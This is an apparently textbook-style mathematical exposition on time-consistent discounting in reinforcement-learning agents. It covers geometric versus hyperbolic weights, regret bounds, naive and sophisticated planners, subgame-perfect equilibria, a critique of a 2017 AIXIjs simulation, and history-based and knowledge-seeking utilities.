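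The choice between 100 and 110 dollars is an environment of this kind. With hyperbolic weights, the weight of day 31 relative to day 30 is 31/32 on day 0 and 1/2 on day 30. The ratio of the payments, 100/110, lies between these two numbers, so the agent's preference reverses. It would also reverse if the earlier payment were any other amount between 55 dollars and about 106.56 dollars.

### Why a consistent sliding discount must be geometric

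Under a sliding discount, reward $r_t$ has weight $d_{t-k}$ at step $k$. Apply the theorem to steps 1 and 2. It requires $d_{t-2}=\alpha_2\,d_{t-1}$ for all $t\ge2$, which is the same as

$$d_{n+1}=\frac{1}{\alpha_2}\,d_n\qquad\text{for all } n\ge0.$$

Each weight is therefore the previous one times the constant $\gamma=1/\alpha_2$, so $d_n=d_0\gamma^n$. Weights cannot exceed 1, which rules out $\gamma>1$, and $\gamma=1$ means no discounting. If the weights also have a finite sum, the discounting must be geometric.

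Robert Strotz first obtained this result, in continuous time, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period and can revise the plan at any moment. Under the best plan, a little more consumption has the same weighted benefit at every date. Strotz showed that the person will choose the same plan again at every later moment if and only if the discount function falls at a constant percentage rate. He explained that the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a person dividing consumption between 1957 and 1958 makes the same decision in 1956 as in 1957.

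Strotz also noted that for an agent to keep to its plans, its weights at a later time must be a positive multiple of its earlier ones. But he assumed that the weights depend only on the delay until a reward, and the two conditions together make the weights geometric. Lattimore and Hutter dropped his assumption, which allows many more consistent weightings.

Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, separate the two requirements. Let $D(s,t)$ be the weight that an agent at time $s$ gives to a reward at time $t$, scaled so that a reward at time $s$ has weight 1. Then geometric weights are the only ones, under mild conditions, that satisfy both

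$$D(s,t)=D(s,u)\,D(u,t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad D(s,t)=D(s+h,t+h).$$

The left-hand equation, which Ko and Huh call multiplicativity, is equivalent to Lattimore and Hutter's condition, provided that the current reward always has positive weight. The right-hand equation defines a sliding discount. For hyperbolic weights with $\kappa=1$, $D(1,3)=1/3$ but $D(1,2)\,D(2,3)=1/4$, so multiplicativity fails. For power weights with $\beta=2$, $D(1,3)$ and $D(1,2)\,D(2,3)$ are both $1/9$, as multiplicativity requires, but $D(1,2)=1/4$ and $D(2,3)=4/9$, so the discount is not sliding.

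### The standard weightings and the test

Comparing the weights of neighbouring rewards is enough to test whether a weighting without zeros keeps an agent to its plans. If the weight of reward $t+1$ relative to reward $t$ depends on the step $k$ at which the agent decides, the weighting does not keep the agent to its plans.

| Weighting | Weight of reward $t+1$ relative to reward $t$, at step $k$ | Time-consistent? |
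| --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric | $\gamma$ | yes |
| Hyperbolic | $\frac{1+\kappa(t-k)}{1+\kappa(t-k+1)}$ | no |
| Power | $\left(\frac{t}{t+1}\right)^\beta$ | yes |
| $1/(t(t+1))$ | $\frac{t}{t+2}$ | yes |
| Constant horizon | 1, but 0 at the edge of the window, $t=k+H-1$ | no |
| Fixed lifetime | 1, but 0 at the last step, $t=m$ | yes |
| No discounting | 1 | yes |
| Even-numbered rewards only, with weights $\gamma^t$ | $\gamma^2$ from one even-numbered reward to the next | yes |
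| Only reward 100 | no second reward to compare | yes |
| Geometric, with a factor $\gamma_k$ that changes with age | $\gamma_k$ | no |

Raising the hyperbolic denominator to a power above 1 makes the sum finite, but the agent can still abandon its plans because the ratio between two rewards' weights still depends on $k$. The constant horizon fails because rewards beyond it have zero weight and it moves forward at every step. With $H=20$, reward 21 has no weight at step 1 and full weight at step 2. The fixed lifetime also has a cutoff, but it stays at step $m$, so it does not cause this problem.

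Lattimore and Hutter note that every weighting that keeps an agent to its plans uses one fixed list of weights by reward index, apart from irrelevant scaling. As time passes, rewards drop off the front of the list, but the remaining weights stay in the same proportions. A designer can therefore choose any list of weights, with as many zeros and jumps as desired, and the agent will keep to its plans. The agent that at step 1 schedules all its maintenance for odd-numbered steps still wants to do so at step 50. If it instead ignored rewards an odd number of steps *away*, the steps it ignored would alternate between even-numbered and odd-numbered ones, and it would keep wanting to reschedule.

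Strotz illustrates the distinction with a glass of champagne. The weight he gives to drinking it next September 26 could depend on how far away that date is, or on the fact that it is his birthday. Only the dependence on distance can make him change his mind, because the distance shrinks as the day approaches while the date of his birthday stays the same.

Hyperbolic weights also become consistent if the agent always counts delays from time zero, as in Moghimi, Coache and Ku's *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026). In the dollar example, day 30 keeps its weight of 1/31 and day 31 its weight of 1/32, so the agent still prefers the 110 dollars when day 30 arrives. The curve has the same shape as before, so the reversal must have come from counting delays from the current day.

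Fixing the weights makes the best action depend on the date. On day 0, this agent takes 100 dollars immediately over 110 dollars a day later, but on day 30 it waits for the 110. A policy that depends only on the current state can't do both. Moghimi and colleagues criticise an earlier hyperbolic method by Fedus and colleagues for using such a policy, and they report better results on Atari games when the policy can depend on time.

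An agent can become more patient with age without breaking its plans if the relative weights of future rewards stay the same. With power weights, for example, the weight of reward 101 relative to reward 100 is the same at step 1 as at step 100, so the agent's first weight vector already includes its later patience. An agent that uses geometric weights with a factor of 0.2 at step 1 and 0.9 at step 50 can break its plans. Given a choice between a reward of 0.5 at step 50 and a reward of 1 at step 51, it plans at step 1 to take the earlier reward but switches to the later one at step 50. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies agents of this kind, which have a new objective at each step even though every objective is geometric.

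Economists distinguish three properties that are easy to confuse here. In terms of a choice between two payments, they are:

- **Time consistency:** if the two dates are fixed, the choice is the same on whatever day the agent makes it.
- **Time invariance:** if the two delays are fixed, the choice is the same on whatever day the agent makes it.
- **Stationarity:** on any one day, postponing both payments equally does not affect the choice.

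Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, shows that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Geometric weights with a constant factor have all three properties. Hyperbolic weights have only time invariance, power weights have only time consistency, and geometric weights with a changing factor have only stationarity. Millner and Heal (2018) object that some economists have used "time consistency" to mean time invariance and stationarity together, a stronger requirement that would exclude power weights.

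The distinction affects how to read experiments on people. If someone prefers 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, and on the same day prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, that person's preferences are not stationary. To find out whether the person will change plans, an experimenter has to ask again 30 days later. Halevy measured both kinds of reversal. At least half of his subjects were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. Among the inconsistent subjects, about half had stationary preferences. A single day's answers are therefore weak evidence that someone will break a plan, or that hyperbolic weights are the reason.

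### How much a small inconsistency costs

The test for time consistency is exact, so a geometric agent that recalculates its weights at every step, with slightly different rounding errors each time, counts as time-inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter prove a continuity theorem showing that such an agent loses very little.

Let $\pi_D$ be the policy of an agent that, at each step, takes the action that is best under its current vector, without anticipating that the vector will change. Its regret is the value it loses compared with sticking to the original plan, measured by the first vector:

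$$\text{regret}=\max_\pi V^\pi_{d^1}(h_{<1})-V^{\pi_D}_{d^1}(h_{<1}).$$

The difference between successive vectors, on the rewards that remain at the later step, is

$$\Delta_k=\sum_{t\ge k+1}\left|d^k_t-d^{k+1}_t\right|.$$

For any $\varepsilon>0$, let $T$ be the first step from which the remaining rewards can add at most $\varepsilon$ to the expected value of any policy under $d^1$. The theorem is that, with rewards between 0 and 1,

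$$\text{regret}\le\varepsilon+\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\Delta_k.$$

The proof compares policies that stop replanning at different steps. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy that acts like $\pi_D$ before step $k$ and then sticks to the best plan under $d^k$, so $\pi_1$ is the original plan. Since $\pi_1$ and $\pi_T$ take the same first action, switching the weights from $d^1$ to $d^2$ changes the gap between their values by at most $\Delta_1$. Under $d^2$, policy $\pi_2$ is at least as good as $\pi_1$, so the gap between $\pi_1$ and $\pi_T$ under $d^1$ is at most $\Delta_1$ plus the gap between $\pi_2$ and $\pi_T$ under $d^2$. Repeating this step adds $\Delta_2$, $\Delta_3$ and so on, until the remaining gap is between $\pi_T$ and itself, which is zero. Finally, $\pi_T$ and $\pi_D$ act identically before step $T$, so their values under $d^1$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

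Suppose the geometric agent with rounding errors has $\gamma=0.95$ and every weight is off by at most one part in a million. Then $\Delta_k$ is at most two millionths of the total weight after step $k$. Summing this over all steps gives a regret of at most about 0.0007, while a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 19.

Rescaling the vectors changes the differences $\Delta_k$ but not the agent's behaviour, so one can rescale the later vectors in whatever way gives the smallest bound. For example, geometric weights have $\Delta_k=0$ at every step when written as $\gamma^t$, but $\Delta_k=1$ at every step when written as $\gamma^{t-k}$, which makes the bound useless.

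Lattimore and Hutter also apply the theorem to an agent that has consistent weights $\gamma_t$ but can plan only $N$ steps ahead, so that it treats all later weights as zero. One new reward comes into view at each step, so $\Delta_k=\gamma_{k+N}$, and the regret is at most

$$\gamma_{N+1}+\gamma_{N+2}+\dots+\gamma_{2N}.$$

With geometric weights and $\gamma=0.95$, planning 100 steps ahead limits the regret to about 0.11, out of a maximum value of 18.9. Planning 20 steps ahead limits it to 4.4, out of a maximum of 12.2. With a constant horizon, where every weight in the window is 1, the bound equals the maximum value, so it guarantees nothing.

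The bound is nearly tight. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case, shown here with $T=12$, in which an agent gives no weight to the reward at the current step and full weight to all later rewards up to step 11. At step 11, it gives a weight of 0.01 to the reward at step 12. The agent can leave a corridor at any step $k$ up to 11 and receive $1-0.01^{k-1}$ at every step from $k$ to 11. If it never leaves, it receives a single reward of 0.01 at step 12.

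At step 1, the best plan is to leave at step 2 and collect 0.99 ten times, for a value of 9.9. But at step 2 the immediate reward no longer counts, so leaving at step 3 looks slightly better. This repeats at every later step, so the agent never leaves. The first vector gives the reward at step 12 no weight, so under it the agent ends up with a value of 0 and a regret of 9.9, against a bound of 10.02. Successive vectors differ by only about one reward's weight, but these differences add up to the full 9.9 the agent had planned to collect.

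### What the theorem does not cover

Since consistency means agreement in every environment, an inconsistent weighting may do no harm in a particular one. When an agent guesses coin tosses with known odds, each guess affects only the current reward, so the hyperbolic agent makes the same guesses as the geometric one. Even in the dollar example, the hyperbolic agent would keep to its plan if the earlier payment were 50 dollars. Lattimore and Hutter observe that game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead rarely have serious problems, presumably because few games have rewards that keep improving as the player waits.

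Simulations by Lamont and colleagues are consistent with this. They gave an agent a repeated choice between a small immediate reward and a large one several steps away, and checked whether each action matched the plan from the step before. The agent always followed its plan with geometric or power weights. It departed from its plan with only one of the eleven hyperbolic weightings they tried, but in that case it did so at every step.

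The theorem also covers only agents that maximise weighted sums of rewards. In the example of the machine with the steady and bold buttons, the agent that maximises the smaller of its two payouts has no discount vector, so the theorem does not apply to it. That agent keeps to its plan because it applies the same utility function to the whole history at both steps.

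## What agents do when their weightings change

If the relative weights an agent gives to future rewards change over time, a plan it made at step 1 can look wrong to it at step 50. How it behaves depends on whether it anticipates this change. Economists call people naive if they plan each day as if their current weights will last, and sophisticated if they predict their own later choices and plan around them. The same terms apply to artificial agents.

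### Re-planning at every step

Lattimore and Hutter call the naive agent's behaviour the mixed policy. It is the policy $\pi_D$ from their regret bound, under which the agent takes only the first action of each plan before planning again.

Strotz described the same behaviour in a consumer who, at each review, switches to the best plan for the remaining stock. The path the consumer actually follows therefore consists of the opening parts of many plans. Strotz called someone who does this without noticing a "spendthrift".

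Two plans that tie at step 1 under $d^1$ may have very different values under $d^2$. Lattimore and Hutter therefore prove their results about the mixed policy for every way of breaking ties.

The mixed policy can go badly wrong in a very simple environment. The agent can collect a single payoff at any one step, and the payoff at step $t$ is $\frac{t}{t+1}$, so it is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, and so on. Every other reward is zero. The table compares two agents in this environment. One has a constant horizon of $H=2$, so it counts only the current reward and the next one. The other is a geometric agent with weights $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma=0.9$.

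| Step at which the agent collects | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| Value at step 1, $H=2$ | 0.5 | **0.667** | 0 | 0 |
| Value at step 2, $H=2$ | – | 0.667 | **0.75** | 0 |
| Value at step 3, $H=2$ | – | – | 0.75 | **0.8** |
| Value at any step, geometric | 0.450 | 0.540 | **0.547** | 0.525 |

At step 1 the constant-horizon agent plans to collect at step 2. At step 2 the payoff of 3/4 has come into view, so it plans to collect at step 3. It postpones collecting at every step and ends up with nothing. The geometric agent plans to collect at step 3 and does. In general, waiting one more step is worthwhile for a geometric agent if and only if

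$$\gamma>1-\frac{1}{(t+1)^2},$$

and for any $\gamma<1$ this eventually fails.

Unlike the earlier undiscounted agent, which had no best policy, this agent has a best plan under each vector but abandons it one step later. Looking further ahead does not help. With $H=20$, the agent always plans to collect 19 steps from now and gets nothing, whereas an agent with $H=1$, which counts only the current reward, takes 1/2 immediately.

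Some inconsistent weightings pass this test. For example, a hyperbolic agent with $\kappa=0.1$ plans at step 1 to collect at step 3, and does so.

### Planning around one's own later choices

A sophisticated agent takes into account what it will actually do later. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent as a series of players, one per step. The player at step $k$ chooses only that step's action and ranks the resulting rewards with the vector $d^k$.

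In the example, $d^1=[2,1,2]$ and $d^2=[*,3,1]$, where the star is the weight of a past reward and no longer matters. At step 1 the agent can take a reward of 4, which ends the game, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2, or take 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3.

| Rewards | Value under $d^1$ | Value under $d^2$, once at step 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
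| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

(Dividing all the weights by 3 and all the rewards by 4 would bring them into the usual range without affecting any comparison.)

A naive agent continues at step 1 because it plans to collect rewards of 1, 1 and 3, for a value of 9. At step 2, under its new weights, it prefers the immediate reward of 3, and it ends up with a value of 5 by its step 1 weights. A sophisticated agent works backwards and sees that continuing leads to 5, so it takes the reward of 4 instead, for a value of 8.

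The agent could do better still if it could restrict its later choices. Strotz calls this precommitment and lists it as one of two rational responses to this kind of conflict. A person can remove the later option or attach a penalty to it. In the example, any penalty over 1 for taking the 3 would be enough, since at step 2 it lowers the value of that choice from 9 to below 6. The agent would then collect 1, 1, 3 and never incur the penalty. Precommitment raises the value at step 1 from 8 to 9, and since $d^1$ gives the current reward a weight of 2, the agent would give up as much as 0.5 of that reward to arrange it.

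An agent with no such device can instead treat its future disobedience as a further constraint and choose the best plan it will actually follow. Robert Pollak studied this approach in *Consistent Planning* (1968). Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari, in *On the Existence of a Consistent Course of Action when Tastes Are Changing* (1973), treated each decision date as a separate player and looked for an equilibrium among them. Lattimore and Hutter extended the idea to discrete time, uncertain environments and arbitrary discount matrices.

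The resulting definition is that a policy $\pi$ is a subgame-perfect equilibrium policy if, for every step $t$ and every history $h_{<t}$,

$$V^{\pi}_{d^t}(h_{<t})\ \ge\ V^{\tilde\pi}_{d^t}(h_{<t})$$

for every policy $\tilde\pi$ that differs from $\pi$ only in its actions at step $t$. In other words, the agent never gains, by its weights at the time, from changing its current action while its other actions stay as they are. The condition covers histories that the policy itself never reaches. In the example, the choice at step 2 has to be one the agent would really make there, even though it takes the 4 and never gets that far.

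All the players agree if the weights are time-consistent, and an equilibrium policy then has the same value as the original plan and the mixed policy.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

Lattimore and Hutter prove that this game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium for any discount matrix, under the same conditions that guarantee a best policy for a single discount vector. This needs a proof because some infinite games have no such equilibrium, and an endless interaction has no last step to work backwards from, which is how one finds an equilibrium in a finite game.

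The proof starts by setting all rewards after step $n$ to zero, for each $n$, and finding an equilibrium policy $\pi_n$ by working backwards from step $n$. This gives an infinite sequence of policies $\pi_1,\pi_2,\pi_3,\dots$, which need not converge.

There are finitely many first actions, so infinitely many policies on the list share the same one. Among those, infinitely many also agree on what to do at step 2 after every possible history, because there are finitely many such histories. Repeating the argument gives a policy $\pi$ such that, for every $i$, some $\pi_n$ with $n\ge i$ agrees with $\pi$ on the first $i$ steps.

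We still need to check that $\pi$ is an equilibrium in the full game. Take any step $t$ and history $h_{<t}$, and choose $i$ large enough that rewards after step $i$ add at most $\delta$ to the value of any policy under $d^t$. Up to step $i$, $\pi$ and the matching $\pi_n$ earn the same rewards, and they still do if we make the same change to both at step $t$. The change cannot improve $\pi_n$ in the shortened game, so it improves $\pi$ in the full game by at most $2\delta$. Since $\delta$ can be as small as we like, the change does not improve $\pi$ at all.

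The waiting example shows why the proof has to select from the list. If the agent has $H=2$ and the game ends after step $n$, it collects at step $n$ because it has nothing to wait for. At step $n-1$ it waits, because it will collect a larger payoff next. At step $n-2$ it collects, because if it waits it will wait again at step $n-1$, and the payoff at step $n$ is beyond its horizon. So the agent collects at even-numbered steps if $n$ is even and at odd-numbered steps if $n$ is odd. The policies $\pi_n$ therefore alternate as $n$ grows, and those for even $n$ converge to a different equilibrium from those for odd $n$.

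### Too many equilibria

The agent collects 1/2 at step 1 in one of these equilibria and 2/3 at step 2 in the other. Both are better than the naive agent's zero. A horizon of $H$ steps gives $H$ equilibria, and in each one the agent is ready to collect at every $H$th step. For $H=20$, the reward ranges from 1/2 to 20/21, depending on the equilibrium.

The definition does not say which equilibrium to follow. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the player at step 1 moves first, and so should wait, which leads to the 2/3. But the player at step 2 could argue the same way. By switching to the other equilibrium it would wait once more and expect 3/4 at step 3, and an agent that accepts this argument every time is back to waiting forever. The suggestion only works if the agent can stick to the equilibrium it chose, and the original difficulty was that it could not stick to its plans. Lattimore and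 Hutter list the choice of equilibrium as an open question, and regard it as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

A sophisticated agent also has to know all of its future discount vectors. Even when it knows them and there is only one equilibrium, foresight can leave it worse off. Suppose a hyperbolic agent with $\kappa=1$ can accept one of four payments: 10 dollars on day 1, 18 on day 2, 33 on day 3 or 60 on day 4.

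- **Naive:** on day 1 the agent plans to wait for the 60 dollars, which are worth 60/4 = 15 to it. On day 2 they are worth 20, still more than the 18 on offer. On day 3 they are worth only 30, so it takes the 33.
- **Sophisticated:** the agent knows that on day 3 it would take the 33 dollars. On day 2 these are worth 16.5, so it would take the 18. On day 1 the 18 dollars are worth 9, so it takes the 10.

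By the day 1 weights, the naive agent's 33 dollars are worth 11 and the sophisticated agent's 10 dollars are worth 10, so the game-theoretic approach raises the regret from changing plans in this example, from 4 to 5. Lattimore and Hutter say that the approach "may dramatically decrease" this regret, and in their own example it cuts it from 4 to 1.

### Behaviour that no fixed weighting explains

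A sophisticated agent cannot always be described as an ordinary agent that maximises some other list of weights. Lattimore and Hutter give a counterexample. At step 1 the agent has no real choice, and a coin toss sends it to a left or a right branch. The left branch is the game with rewards of 4, 3 and 1, with both the game and its vectors shifted one step later. The right branch is identical except that the tempting reward of 3 is reduced to 1.

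On the left, the sophisticated agent takes the 4, as before. On the right, it passes up the 4 because it can count on itself to carry out the plan worth 9. After continuing, it will prefer to take 1 and then 3, because the alternative is to take 1 and stop.

In either branch, an agent with fixed weights $w_2,w_3,w_4$ on steps 2 to 4 can get the rewards 4, 0, 0 or the rewards 1, 1, 3. It takes the 4 on the left only if $4w_2\ge w_2+w_3+3w_4$, and passes it up on the right only if the opposite inequality holds. The sophisticated agent can choose differently in the two branches because its choice depends on an option it never takes, the 3 that would have tempted it later.

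The two inequalities allow a tie. With weights of 3, 3 and 2, both sequences are worth 12, so the sophisticated agent's policy is one of several best policies. Lattimore and Hutter's argument assumes strict preferences, which we can get by raising the 4 on the right to 4.2. The sophisticated agent still passes it up, since $2\times4.2=8.4$ is less than 9, but a fixed weighting would now have to satisfy $4w_2\ge w_2+w_3+3w_4\ge4.2w_2$, which is possible only if all three weights are zero.

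*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* gives a similar example. An agent discounts with a factor of 0.1 at its first step and 0.8 at every later step. With a constant factor of 0.1 it would stay in its starting state, and with a constant factor of 0.8 it would move to a second state. The sophisticated agent instead moves to a third state, where it gets a reward of 4 immediately and 3 at every later step, because it knows that if it stayed, it would move to the second state at the next step, for an immediate reward of 0.

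The same paper examines how hard it is to find such policies. Lattimore and Hutter's proof does not help, because it does not specify which policies to select from the list. If the discount factors approach a limit at which there is essentially one best policy, the paper shows how to construct an equilibrium in which the agent follows one fixed rule from some step on. But deciding whether any equilibrium starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With a constant discount factor, an algorithm can find a best policy in polynomial time.

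### A simulation from 2017

Lamont and colleagues tested the naive agent in AIXIjs, a program Aslanides wrote to run small versions of AIXI-style agents in a web browser. They used an agent that knew its environment, so that only the weights could make a difference.

The agent can take two actions in this environment. The first gives a reward of 4 immediately and returns the agent to the start. The second gives nothing five times in a row and 1,000 the sixth time, after which the cycle begins again. Taking the first action partway through the cycle forfeits the agent's progress. An agent that always takes the second action averages a reward of about 167 per step.

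The agent planned by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. For geometric and hyperbolic weights, it looked 10 steps ahead with 10,000 samples. For power weights, which needed finer distinctions, it looked 7 steps ahead with 100,000 samples. For these weights, Lamont and colleagues also reduced the setting that controls how readily the search tries unpromising moves, from 0.01 to 0.001.

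Over 200 steps they report three totals:

| Behaviour | Total reward | Made up of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic: always takes the 4 | 792 | 198 small rewards |
| Far-sighted: always goes for the 1,000 | 33,000 | 33 large rewards |
| Power weights, $\beta=1.01$ | 15,412 | 15 large and 103 small rewards |

Geometric agents were myopic for $\gamma$ up to 0.4, far-sighted from 0.6, and erratic at 0.5. The power-weighted agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then alternated between the two rewards, and finally pursued only the large one. The hyperbolic agent with $\kappa=1.8$ procrastinated. At every step it planned to take the small reward of 4 once more and then set off for the large reward of 1,000, but it never set off. It scored 792, the same as an agent that ignores the large reward.

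The published weights do not produce all of these results. For geometric weights, going for the large reward is better when

$$1000\,\gamma^5>4\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^5),$$

which puts the switch at $\gamma\approx0.36$. The reported switch is somewhat higher, and errors in the tree search might account for that.

The hyperbolic result is much further off. With $\kappa=1.8$, a reward five steps away has a weight of $1/(1+1.8\times5)=1/10$, so setting off immediately for the reward of 1,000 is worth 100. Taking one small reward first and then setting off is worth about 89, and collecting small rewards for ten steps is worth about 9. The agent should therefore have set off immediately, as it should have for every tested $\kappa$ from 1 to 3.

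The full paper also describes the agent as myopic for $\kappa$ below 1.8 and far-sighted above it, even though a larger $\kappa$ shrinks distant rewards more. Lamont and colleagues state the reverse in the shorter conference version, which is very likely what they meant, but that does not explain why the switch happens at 1.8.

The power-weighted agent should not have had a myopic phase. At step 1, the reward at step 6 has a weight of $6^{-1.01}\approx0.164$, so the reward of 1,000 is worth about 164, compared with about 10 for seven steps of small rewards. The weighting favours the large reward even more as the agent ages.

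Either the program used different weights from the printed ones, or the search overlooked better plans. Lamont and colleagues identify the version of the code behind the hyperbolic runs, so it should be possible to check which explanation is right. Until someone does, the runs illustrate myopia, procrastination and growing patience, but they are not evidence about which parameters cause them.

Hyperbolic weights lead to procrastination in this environment, but only at a larger $\kappa$. For an agent that looks 10 steps ahead, the printed formula implies that $\kappa$ must exceed about 8.1. With $\kappa=10$, setting off now is worth about 19.8 and taking one more small reward first is worth about 20.5, so a naive agent stays forever and collects 800 in 200 steps.

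A sophisticated agent with the same weights and the same 10-step view has an equilibrium much like those in the waiting example. When at the start, it sets off on even-numbered steps and takes the small reward on odd-numbered ones. It would rather delay by one step than set off immediately, but it would not choose to delay by two. At even-numbered steps, it sets off because it knows that if it delayed, it would delay again at the next step. A full cycle takes six steps, so it always returns to the start at an even-numbered step and sets off again. It therefore collects the 1,000 every six steps, for a total of about 33,000.

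## Utility functions on whole histories

Every agent so far has added up weighted rewards, except the one that maximised the smaller of its two payouts. In a weighted sum, each reward contributes independently of the others, so a weighted sum cannot represent some ordinary preferences, whatever the weights.

Suppose an agent will get two rewards, each 0 or 1, and can choose between two coin tosses. The mixed toss gives rewards of 1 and then 0 on heads, and 0 and then 1 on tails. The all-or-nothing toss gives 1 twice on heads and 0 twice on tails. With weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, both tosses have an expected value of $\frac12(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)$, so an agent that adds up weighted rewards is always indifferent between them. The agents in this table are not:

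| What the agent values | Expected value of the mixed toss | Expected value of the all-or-nothing toss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its worst moment (the smaller reward) | 0 | 1/2 |
| A streak (1 if it ever gets two rewards of 1 in a row, otherwise 0) | 0 | 1/2 |
| Variety (the number of different rewards it gets) | 2 | 1 |
| A target (1 if its rewards total at least 1, otherwise 0) | 1 | 1/2 |

A designer can sometimes get around this by including the bonus for a streak or a target in the rewards, which a later section covers.

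### One number for a complete history

A history utility, like the one in Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI, is a function $u$ that assigns a number to each complete history. The value of a policy after the history $h_{<k}$ is then

$$V^\pi_\mu(h_{<k})=\mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu\left[u(a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots)\mid h_{<k}\right].$$

The discounted sum is the special case $u=\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma_tr_t$. As before, the past rewards in this sum don't affect the agent's choices.

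With other utilities, the past can matter a lot. In the earlier two-button machine, steady pays 1 or 2 with equal probability, and bold pays 2 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent gets two presses and cares only whether its payouts total at least 3.

| First payout | Chance of reaching 3 if it presses steady | Chance of reaching 3 if it presses bold | Better press |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
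| 0 | 0 | 0 | either |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | bold |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | steady |

The agent first chooses steady, which gives it a 0.9 chance of success, compared with 0.8 for bold. After a payout of 1 or 2, it makes the opposite choice from the agent that maximised its worse payout.

This agent's choices depend on the past, but like any agent with a fixed history utility, it never abandons a plan. Suppose $\pi$ is a best plan at the start, and the agent reaches a history $h$ that has probability $p>0$ under $\pi$. If another policy had an expected utility higher by $\delta$ from there on, the agent could have planned from the start to follow $\pi$ and switch to that policy after $h$. This would have raised its expected utility by $p\,\delta$, so $\pi$ would not have been a best plan.

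For example, an agent that plans to press steady twice has a 0.75 chance of reaching the target. A payout of 1 occurs half the time, and switching to bold after it raises the chance of success in that case by 0.3. The overall chance is then 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.9, the best plan's chance.

The proof requires only that the expected utilities exist and that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It again ignores hypotheses that stop predicting. It does not cover histories with probability zero. For example, a best plan for the machine starts with steady, so what the plan prescribes after a first press of bold does not affect its value.

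### A utility at every step

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, use an earlier form of history utility, with two functions instead of one. The first, $u(h)$, assigns a number to each finite history, so the agent gets a new utility at every step. The second is a horizon function $w(t,k)$, which gives the weight that an agent at step $t$ puts on its utility at step $k$. The agent at step $t$ maximises

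$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge t}w(t,k)\,u(h_{1:k})\right],$$

where $h_{1:k}$ is the history up to and including the percept at step $k$. If $u$ is simply the latest reward, this is the value under a discount matrix, with $d^t_k=w(t,k)$.

Different choices of $u$ and $w$ give the four agents that Ring and Orseau compare. In the table, $n$ is the length of the history $h$, and $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the environments that are consistent with $h$.

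| Agent | Utility $u(h)$ | Horizon function $w(t,k)$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-seeking | the latest reward, $r_n$ | 1 if $k-t\le m$, otherwise 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 if the agent reaches its goal at step $n$, otherwise 0 | $2^{t-k}$ |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 if $k-t\le m$, otherwise 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | 1 if $k-t=m$, otherwise 0 |

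The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal at most once, and its goal depends only on what it observes.

An agent with a history of length $n$ is at step $t=n+1$ and has not yet acted, so the first utility it can affect is the one at $k=t$. The window $k-t\le m$ therefore covers $m+1$ steps. The original describes the prediction-seeking agent's utility in terms of its *next* observation, which is not yet part of $h$. The utility in the table instead compares the latest observation with the prediction the agent made just before it.

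In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) writes all four horizon functions in terms of the delay $k-t$ alone, so they are sliding discounts. The goal-seeking agent's discount is geometric, so that agent keeps to its plans.

The other three horizon functions are time-inconsistent. The reward-seeking agent has a constant horizon, so it can wait forever for a payoff that grows at each step, as an earlier example showed. The prediction-seeking agent has the same horizon and can postpone an easy prediction in the same way.

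The knowledge-seeking agent values only how much it will know $m$ steps from now. Suppose it has a telescope that it can use only once and that gets slightly sharper at every step. If $m$ is at least 1, the agent always plans to use the telescope $m$ steps from now, so it never uses it. But in most situations delay harms this agent less than it harms the others, because what it learns while waiting still counts later.

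### Agents that seek knowledge

Ring and Orseau treat each possible environment as a deterministic program. Each observation then eliminates the programs that predicted something else, and $\rho(h)$, the total weight of the remaining programs, falls. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to make it fall as far as possible, so it prefers experiments whose results it cannot predict. An experiment with two equally likely results leaves half of the current weight, while one whose results have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 leaves an expected share of $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$.

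They describe this as maximising the entropy (the standard measure of unpredictability) of the agent's inputs. Matching entropy exactly would require the utility $-\log\rho(h)$, which can lead to different choices from $-\rho(h)$. For example, an experiment with a 75% chance of one result and a 1% chance of each of 25 others has an entropy of about 1.97 bits, against 1 bit for a fair coin, so an agent that maximises entropy prefers the experiment. But the experiment leaves an expected 56.5% of the weight, against 50% for the coin, so an agent with utility $-\rho(h)$ prefers the coin.

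*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) presents the original knowledge-seeking agent as halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, which predicts observations with a complexity-weighted mixture but takes no actions. The agent needs no teacher to give it rewards, since its only aim is to explore its world completely. Orseau proves that, for a class of horizon functions, its behaviour approaches that of an agent that knows its environment. AIXI has no such guarantee and can stop exploring too early, like the geometric agent that never tried the second lever.

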